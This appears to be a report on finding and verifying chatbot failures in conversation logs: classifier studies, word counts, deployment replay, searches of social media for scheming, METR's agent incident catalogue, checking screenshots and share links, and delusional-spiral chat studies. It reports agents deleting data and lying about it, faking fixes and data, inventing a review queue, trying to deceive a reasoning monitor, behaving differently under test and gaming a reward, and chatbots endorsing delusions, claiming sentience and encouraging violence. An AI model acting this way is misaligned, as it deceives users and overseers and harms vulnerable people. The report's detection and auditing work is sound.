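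Sheahan did not give the models a list of failures to look for. The models found one conversation in which a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, and ChatGPT insisted it was a different one. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. This resembles the false promise to escalate that misled Allan Brooks. But a search that starts with users' worsening moods will tend to miss people who are delighted with a failure, like those who emailed Altman in March 2025.

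### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues used classifiers and grouping to study conversations that may leave people less able to run their own lives. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a chat log rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user lets it decide whether a partner is a bad person.

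The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote short descriptions of the more worrying behaviour, and the researchers grouped these descriptions using Clio's method.

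Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and tell it.

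Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average rated conversation. A company that searches only its negative ratings will miss many of these failures, and one that trains its model to earn positive ratings may make them more common. In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who sends feedback.

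It is harder to say how far the exact rates can be trusted. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and missed the rest. The published margins of error account only for random sampling error. If the two models together had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 severe cases would be mistakes.

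Privacy rules also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could easily miss gradual failures.

### Counting goblins

The simplest of these methods is to count how often a word appears in each model's answers and compare the results. This doesn't require a second model to judge the conversations, but someone has to notice the word first.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

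A percentage increase doesn't show how common a word is. If goblins had appeared in four answers out of a million, a 175% rise would bring that to 11 in a million. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. A second increase in goblin mentions, after GPT-5.4 came out, prompted the analysis that led to the cause.

This time OpenAI compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered several personalities at the time, and "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did. If ChatGPT had been following an internet trend, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be more evenly spread.

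The comparison pointed OpenAI to the training of the Nerdy personality. During that training, a program scored the model's answers on how well they fitted the playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the program tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The model learned to mention these creatures, and it also did so in conversations without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as training material, which probably strengthened the habit.

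OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, stopped rewarding mentions of the creatures and filtered those mentions out of its training data. It had to check each word separately, because the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still mentioned goblins too often, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. People found this instruction before OpenAI had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

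People noticed the odd references to goblins, a count confirmed the pattern, and a comparison between settings led to the cause. A classifier for harmful content would probably not have flagged these answers, because the references were harmless.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The methods so far find failures after users have met them. OpenAI has also used stored conversations to look for failures in a model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

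1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use classifiers to count the known kinds and forecast how common each will be after release.
5. Release the model, measure the same behaviour in real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

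Staff have to define the known kinds of misbehaviour for the count, but the search in step 3 can find others. The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering several versions of GPT-5. One version, GPT-5.1, had a habit called calculator hacking, in which it used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers found that their search would have exposed the habit before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the test.

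They also forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the GPT-5 models, they compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

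OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which replay predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was more useful for the behaviours that changed a lot, which a company most needs to know about.

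Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. Replay also has an advantage over artificial tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled as tests about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones and nearly all of the artificial tests.

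OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. Because the new model writes only one answer, replay cannot show how it would influence a user over several weeks.

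### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Nearly all these results share a weakness. The company holds the conversations, defines the failure, often grades with its own model, and decides what to publish, so an outsider who doubts OpenAI's 0.07% figure cannot recount the conversations to check it.

Outsiders can check some of the methods on public data. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models and, according to OpenAI, explicitly consented to the collection and release of their chats without identifying details. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common. Sharma and colleagues also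 published their classifiers' instructions, so others can test them on conversations they are free to read. Neither approach would confirm a rate that a company reports for its own users.

Anthropic went further in 2026 by letting three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, use its data to study their own questions. Each received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups were otherwise free to publish what they liked. Anthropic also made the grouped data public.

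This answers the complaint that companies study only the questions that suit them. It does less to reassure someone who doubts the answers, because the outside researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading groupings of conversations, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had caused errors in the tool's output.

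Anthropic also chose partners it already knew, and it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. The three studies examined how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None was designed to verify Anthropic's figures on disempowerment.

A better check would be for independent reviewers to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and publish how often the classifier was wrong. The reviewers would need access to the conversations but would not have to publish them.

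### What closer reading costs users

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and most of them presumably don't expect a stranger to read it. Each step towards a more reliable search reduces their privacy. Somebody has to read a conversation to check a flag. To find a delusion that grows over many chats, the company has to link those chats to one person, which creates a record of that person's mental health. Restricting access has drawbacks too. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers' work on the faults of 2025.

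Grouped summaries are meant to avoid this choice, but they may protect users less than they appear to. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that made its summaries reveal the medical history in an artificial patient's chat in up to 65% of cases. When Anthropic released the data from its pilot, it had not hired anyone to try this attack. It did give privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they could not identify anyone.

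The two sides disagree about what that audit proves. Anthropic considers an attack through planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving more outsiders access gives attackers both an opportunity and a motive, and that the audit did not test for such attackers. They tested artificial chats on their own copy of the system, so their success rate does not measure how often an attack on the real one would work.

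Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group for future studies. This should make individuals harder to identify, but it will also hide smaller failures. With a minimum of 1,000 users, a fault that sent 400 travellers to the wrong train would not appear in the results as its own group.

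## Finding published conversations and checking that they are genuine

Outsiders can search the conversations that users post in public, but not those that OpenAI or Anthropic stores. Companies can search these public posts too, and may find failures that their own classifiers missed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched the social network X for publicly posted conversations. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and findings.

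They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the system's developers or deployers intend. The pursuit is covert if the system hides its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. An assistant that deletes a user's files against instructions and then reports that they are safe meets both conditions. The 698 incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs to meet only one condition, so an assistant that deletes the files and admits it at once can qualify.

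### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search had four stages:

1. *Collection.* The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a share link. Their search terms included "pretend", "without asking" and "yikes". They got 3,391,950 posts from the five months to 12 March 2026.
2. *Coarse filter.* A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, such as advertisements. Its instructions told it to keep borderline posts. This left 183,420, or 5.4%.
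3. *Scoring.* Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any text in the images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. *Removing duplicates.* The researchers grouped posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Some of the 183,420 posts that the paper's abstract calls transcripts are probably not chat logs, because a post could pass the filter with a description of the behaviour and any picture.

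A score of 1 means an ordinary error, 2 means a claim without evidence, and 3 or 4 means an innocent explanation is still plausible. A post scores 5, the minimum to count as an incident, if it shows the behaviour in a screenshot or transcript and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, even if the evidence is partial or somewhat doubtful. A post scoring 7 would concern a sceptical expert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three-quarters) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

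A company that copies this method has to adapt the search terms and the scoring scale to the failures it cares about. The invented 23:40 train would have scored 1 on the existing scale, as an ordinary error. The instructions also told Opus to exclude or heavily penalise posts by users who seemed to be in a paranoid or conspiratorial frame of mind. That filters out many false alarms about scheming, but it could also exclude or penalise posts by someone in Allan Brooks's position. The railway might search for its own name together with "missed", "wrong time" or "no such train", and drop the requirement for an image, since many stranded passengers will complain without one.

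Software removed duplicates in two steps. It first grouped posts with similar wording, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least slightly alike, which left 690 groups. One event, in which an assistant built with the open-source tool OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the original posts.

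The software also merged unrelated events. It grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, but they came from six users with separate losses, so the researchers split them up. They also split five posts about Replit, a programming tool, into five incidents, though judging by their own descriptions there were only two. One post was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up to a second event, and a third was a round-up of several companies' products. One of the two remaining incidents looks like an event that Fortune had reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began.

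A few such errors matter little in a total of 698. However, the researchers manually reviewed only groups of three or more posts, and their appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for that review, so it is unclear how much of the review people did.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two experts each scored 52 posts, and nine language models then scored the same posts three times. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

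κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i, j)

Here i and j are the two scores for a post, O(i, j) is the share of posts that received that pair of scores, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the formula squares the difference, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, while Opus's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models. This doesn't make Opus a better judge than either expert, because the consensus was usually an average of their two scores, which evens out individual quirks, and each expert would probably also have agreed with it more closely than with the other expert. The researchers chose Opus because it did best on these 52 posts, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

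A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect rare mistakes, which matter a great deal when 99.5% of the posts should fail. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 or more to one unsuitable post in 500, those mistakes would make up about 370 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, and the sample would very probably miss them. The experts also judged the same screenshots as Opus, so their agreement shows that Opus rates screenshots much as an expert would, but not that the screenshots are genuine.

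### Whether the rise shows more failures

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the coarse filter grew only by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. The increase in incidents is far too large to be chance, and more people talking about scheming doesn't fully explain it.

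But the count depends on several things at once:

incidents found = uses × failures per use × share posted with evidence × share the search catches

If people used these tools three times as much and became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot of a failure, the count would rise almost fivefold without any change in how often the models failed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise. Many of their cases involve agents, assistants that can act on a computer, such as by running programs or sending email. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several models built for such work followed before March. Users who see an event that draws 112 posts may also learn what to look for and post their own cases.

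More failures probably happened because more agents were doing more work, and a user who loses files is harmed whatever the failure rate. But the study gives little reason to think that a given model became more likely to scheme on a given task. To show that, the researchers would need to know how many tasks had no failures, and only the companies have that number.

Later counts also fit a mixture of causes. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the June figure and about as many as in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen substantially between March and June. Waves of product launches and public attention could produce such swings more easily than a steady worsening of the models. The total for 2026 had passed 1,600 when Eastern Eye published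 *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

Posts reveal events that the press does not cover. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. The search of X found about twice as many cases in July alone, though many of them would be too minor for a journalist to cover.

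### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

The evaluation organisation METR has collected far fewer cases, often with better evidence. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from documents that companies have published, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

Each case has separate scores for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. METR (2026) gives the example of an agent breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some of both, and in five the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased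 the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

METR has the complete record of its own tests, so there is no risk that those cases rest on a user's faked screenshot. Its information on the other cases is often thin, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often Claude misbehaves. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its tests, after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, so the catalogue cannot show how common such behaviour is.

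Neither collection contains much about ordinary chat apps. METR's is about agents, and most of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe involve programming tools or agents with access to someone's email, files or accounts. News readers could easily have missed this. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) gathers 15 articles about the London study, and many of their headlines mention only chatbots.

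A few of the cases do come from chat apps. Over several months, xAI's assistant Grok told a user that suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, were in a review queue. It gave ticket numbers and promised an answer within 48 to 72 hours. According to the study, the queue did not exist. ChatGPT had misled Brooks in a similar way.

### Screenshots, share links and log files

Someone who finds a published log has to establish whether the assistant wrote the words attributed to it and what led it to write them. Three kinds of evidence are common, and some help more than others.

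| Evidence | What a user can alter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Everything | Usually the earlier turns, memories, custom instructions and system prompt |
| Share link to a chat app | The hidden instructions and the choice of answer, but normally not the assistant's words | Memories, custom instructions, system prompt and discarded answers; sometimes earlier turns or attached files |
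| Log file on the user's computer | Everything | Often the system prompt, and anything the program does not record |

Faking a screenshot is easy. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser, and a screenshot taken afterwards will have the company's real fonts and layout, so there is little point in looking for visual flaws. Most published logs are probably still genuine, but important cases need more evidence than a screenshot.

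A log file usually contains much more. Programming tools such as Claude Code save a record of each session, including the commands, the times and often the model's name, and an engineer at AMD used such files in 2026 to document a decline in Claude Code. Forging thousands of consistent lines would be hard, but changing one line is easy and may be all that a dishonest user needs. In one incident from the London study, Claude apparently wrote a message authorising itself to put a website online, then attributed it to the user. Changing the name beside that message in the file would shift the blame between Claude and the user. Only a copy the user could not edit, such as the provider's, would settle who wrote it.

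### How a share link can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked", but they report no test of this. They are right in the narrow sense that, if the web address really belongs to the company, the assistant almost certainly produced the words attributed to it. The company's server displays the page, and an ordinary chat app doesn't let users write the assistant's side of the conversation.

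A shared conversation can mislead readers even if nobody has altered it, because the chatbot may have been following instructions they can't see. Suppose someone who wants to embarrass OpenAI adds a custom instruction to ChatGPT: "If I ask about trains, call me an idiot." They then open a new chat, ask politely about the last train home, receive the insult and share the conversation. OpenAI does not show custom instructions to people who open a share link, so they see only a polite question and an insult.

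A saved memory can have the same effect. A user can also ask for a new answer 50 times and share only the worst, or attach a file containing instructions that the shared page may not display. Some developer tools, such as Google's AI Studio, let users rewrite the model's replies, so a link from one of these is much weaker evidence than a link from a chat app. A screenshot of a share page can be edited like any other screenshot.

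The researchers told Opus to reject posts in which the user had engineered the behaviour, but it can do so only if the engineering is visible. They do not say how many of the 698 incidents are based on share links, and they recommend that future searches prioritise links. This is sensible as long as nobody takes a link as proof that the assistant acted unprompted.

Users can also take a shared page down, so an investigator should save a dated copy through a web archive before doing anything else. If the page contains private details, asking the user first is better, since some people have created share links without realising that search engines could list them.

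### Asking for the full context

The next step is to write to the person who posted the log. A useful request asks for:

- the share link, or the whole conversation from the first message;
- the date and time, with the time zone, and the product and model if the screen shows them;
- a copy of any custom instructions and memories that were switched on;
- any attached files, and whether the user edited a message or asked for the answer again;
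- permission for the company to look up the conversation.

Someone who refuses may have a good reason, such as earlier messages about an illness or an employer's code. The answers to these questions can also change what a log seems to show. In one case from the study, Gemini wrote "Since you've worked with Alembic", referring to a database tool, and the user asked how it knew. Gemini replied that it had only inferred this, but it had used stored personal information, which nobody could have discovered from the first answer alone.

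The study's highest-scoring incident shows how much good context can add. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the proposal was rejected, the agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave this way. Because the agent's post was public, no one had to rely on a screenshot. The prompt is the weakest evidence because it came from the owner, who had a reason to want to look innocent.

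### Looking up the provider's copy

The company that runs the chatbot can compare the published conversation with its stored copy. It can also see whether the user had custom instructions or memories switched on, if it kept the versions in use at the time. A match shows that the assistant wrote the words. If the stored answer differs, the published one is probably fake, but staff should first check that they have the right conversation and haven't missed an answer that the user replaced.

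If staff find no stored copy of a log, they should not announce that it is fake, because the copy may have expired. The user may also have been signed in to another account, or have reached the model through a deployer such as the railway. If the user went through a deployer, the deployer should search first.

Privacy rules can also block the search. At Anthropic, the simplest solution is for the user to press thumbs-down on the answer, which lets staff read the conversation. It helps if the user mentions the public post in the comment, because the feedback will no longer carry a name that staff could match to the post.

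An outsider has to take the company's word for the result, and the company may benefit if people believe an embarrassing log is fake. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious agent incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reviewer of a disputed chat log would need only the stored conversation and the hidden text that went with it.

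### Why failed reruns prove little

A chatbot's model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Many people check a surprising log by typing the same question into the chatbot, and they are usually mistaken when they conclude that the log was fake because the chatbot didn't repeat the behavior.

If a failure occurs in a proportion p of reruns, the chance of not seeing it in n independent reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs 2% of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 50 reruns is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An investigator would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 95% confidence, 50 reruns without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

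Reproducing a rare failure takes roughly 3/p reruns, where p is the probability that the failure occurs in any one answer. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would take about 300,000 reruns. A chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would still produce that failure about 1,000 times daily, and the people posting screenshots would be the users who saw it. Published logs therefore contain many failures that a handful of reruns will not reproduce.

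These figures hold only if each rerun recreates the original conditions, which is difficult for someone outside the company. The investigator needs the earlier turns, the same hidden text and the same version of the model. A test through the API usually lacks the chat app's system prompt, and the developer may have changed the model since the log appeared. It is best to start early and record the version, the settings and the number of tries, including those that did not reproduce the failure.

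A rerun that reproduces the failure shows that the model is capable of it. The original log could still be a forgery by someone who correctly guessed how the model would fail, but that hardly matters to the developer, which now has a fault to fix and a way to trigger it.

### Why the assistant's explanation is weak evidence

People who catch an assistant misbehaving often ask it why, then post the answer as a confession. Several cases in the London study include such a confession. A programming agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly said it had fixed a fault when it hadn't, and made up data to support the claim. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". Another assistant recommended a design that would have kept it at the centre of a system, and admitted to a "control bias" when the user challenged it.

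These explanations may be true, but the assistant's account is weak evidence that they are. It normally has the text of the conversation but no reliable record of the calculations that produced its earlier answer. When a user writes "you lied to me, didn't you?", an apology that gives a motive for lying is a plausible reply, just as a promise to escalate was when Brooks complained. A model trained to please its users is even more likely to agree.

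An investigator can test a confession by accusing the assistant, in copies of the same conversation, of something the log shows it did not do. If it confesses to that too, its first confession is very weak evidence. Checking the facts behind the confession is better still. An investigator can compare the CofounderGPT data with the real data, whatever the agent says about its motives, and xAI knows whether Grokipedia has a review queue.

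Some products also display the model's reasoning before its answer, and screenshots of this reasoning can look like a record of secret thoughts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents that rest mainly on displayed reasoning, because other research has found that it does not always reflect what produced the answer. One of their screenshots appears to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarises its reasoning. They say they could not verify that the screenshot was genuine.

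### The threatening Gemini reply

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the difficulties older adults face. After a series of ordinary answers, Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." The conversation spread online through a share link. Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

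The link led to a page on Google's own site, which made a doctored image very unlikely. It also let readers see the earlier turns, which were homework questions with no request for abuse. The final message was an untidy paste of quiz questions that included the stray word "Listen", which led some readers to suspect that Reddy had given a spoken instruction not shown on the page. The word more probably came from an audio button on the quiz page.

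Readers could not rule out a hidden instruction from the page alone, but Google could have checked. If its records had shown that Reddy provoked the reply, it would have had strong reason to say so. Instead, it accepted that the reply broke its policies, which is good evidence that the reply was genuine and fairly good evidence that Reddy did not engineer it. The evidence would be stronger if Google had said its staff examined the stored conversation and the settings behind it.

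Asking Gemini why it wrote the message would not have helped explain it, and Google's public explanation did not help much either. Google's statement to CBS gave no cause and called the message "non-sensical", which is a poor description of a message that was grammatical, addressed to the reader and consistently hostile.

Google's claim to have prevented similar replies is also hard for outsiders to check. If someone ran the published turns through Gemini 1,000 times and no threat appeared, they could be fairly confident that this conversation now produces one in fewer than 0.3% of tries. But they wouldn't know whether Google had fixed anything, because the rate may already have been below 0.3% in November 2024.

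## Learning from complete chat histories

Gemini's threat to Vidhay Reddy fitted on one page, but a gradual failure, such as ChatGPT's encouragement of Allan Brooks, may contain no message that looks alarming by itself. Someone has to read such a conversation from the start to find out how it went wrong.

### Why some failures take weeks

In a long chat, most of the text the model receives is the chat itself. If the assistant has already praised a theory 20 times, more praise fits the pattern better than a sudden objection. After that much praise, the user also writes about the theory with more confidence, and the model then continues from those messages. Saved memories can carry the pattern into the next chat.

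Researchers call this mutual reinforcement a *delusional spiral*. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who believed they had been through one (*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, 2026). They often started with practical tasks, such as creative work, and drifted towards emotional support, role-play or intensive work on a grand theory. Several came to believe the chatbot was alive. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money. A classifier run only on the early chats would have detected only requests for help with work.

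### Where whole histories come from

Complete chat histories come most directly from users, who can export their chats and donate them to researchers. They can also come from court cases. Relatives who sue a company over a user's death may have access to that user's account, and the company may have to hand over its own records.

Public collections, such as WildChat and sets of share links that search engines listed by accident, are easier to obtain but less useful for this purpose. Both consist mainly of separate conversations, so a researcher can rarely follow one person from the first harmless question to the crisis.

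*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), by a Stanford-led group, is the largest published study of chat histories donated by people harmed in this way. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users.

Even these histories had gaps. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, because a user who edits a message or asks for a new answer starts another branch. Moore and colleagues followed only one branch, usually the one the user last had open, and left out hidden messages. ChatGPT's own export format included the time of each message and the model's name. PDF copies lacked the times, and for nine participants the researchers could not tell which model had answered.

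### Recruiting the 19 users

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers surveyed people about their experiences and asked for their chat logs. They advertised the survey publicly and on a private social media site, and it spread by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation that supports people harmed by chatbots. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. Relatives supplied some of the logs.

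The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. All 19 remaining users showed delusional thinking, as expected from this selection.

One participant supplied 121,415 messages and another 125, and the two largest histories make up almost half of the total. About 81% of the messages whose model the researchers could identify came from chats with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT for much of this period.

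### The 28 codes and how well they worked

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. Five members of the team read samples and drew up a list of behaviours, which they cut from 53 to 28 after repeated trials. Eighteen of these *codes* describe the chatbot's messages and ten describe the user's. They cover delusional content, sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), the relationship between user and chatbot, harm to oneself or others, and the user's mental health. Each has a definition, with examples of what does and doesn't count.

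Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the message. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required 9 for those about harm and a few others.

To check the model's labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Three people judged each of the 560 messages without seeing the model's answer. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 among the three people and 0.57 between the model and their majority answer. The model gave the same answer as the majority 77.9% of the time.

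The model mostly erred by finding too many matches. Among the 280 random messages, it found 49 matches, while the people found only 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, some by a lot. The table shows how well the model applied five codes. The last column is based on very few messages, so it can only separate the fairly reliable codes from the poor ones.

| Code | Average share | Messages labelled | Model's labels that people confirmed |
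|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of the user's messages | 27,677 | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's messages | 50,613 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's messages | 59,822 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims an ability it lacks | 36.7% of the chatbot's messages | 83,342 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbot's messages | 75,450 | 4 of 13 |

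The researchers calculated each percentage as the mean of the 19 participants' individual rates, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415. This stops one or two very heavy users from determining the result, but it also means that 15.5% is not the share of all user messages in the collection.

The finding about sentience is the best supported in the table. In all but one of the histories, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious. The finding about grand significance is much weaker because people rejected most of the labels they checked.

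### Romance, long conversations and crises

All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

The researchers also asked whether some messages come before unusually long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

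log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation).

The value e^β₁ is the remaining length of a conversation after a message with the code, divided by the remaining length after a message without it at the same point. For romantic messages, it was more than 2.

The equation has no term for differences between users. People who fall in love with a chatbot may write a lot anyway, and the same ratio would then appear even if the chatbot's flirting had no effect. A company might conclude that a flirtatious chatbot keeps people talking, which may be true but doesn't follow from the ratio alone.

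The most serious results concern suicidal and violent messages. Two of the researchers read every message that the model had marked as either, and confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after 16.7% of the violent messages and encouraged it after 33.3%.

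The logs contain at least one clear case of this. A user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

The percentages are much less certain than the example. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the rates largely describe a few people's chats. The researchers also checked the chatbot's replies less thoroughly than the users' messages. In the validation sample, people confirmed the label for only three of the ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating violence.

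### What 19 volunteers cannot show

The study cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. Its participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many other people had similar chats without harm, or were harmed but never heard of the survey. OpenAI and Anthropic based their published prevalence figures on much larger sets of conversations.

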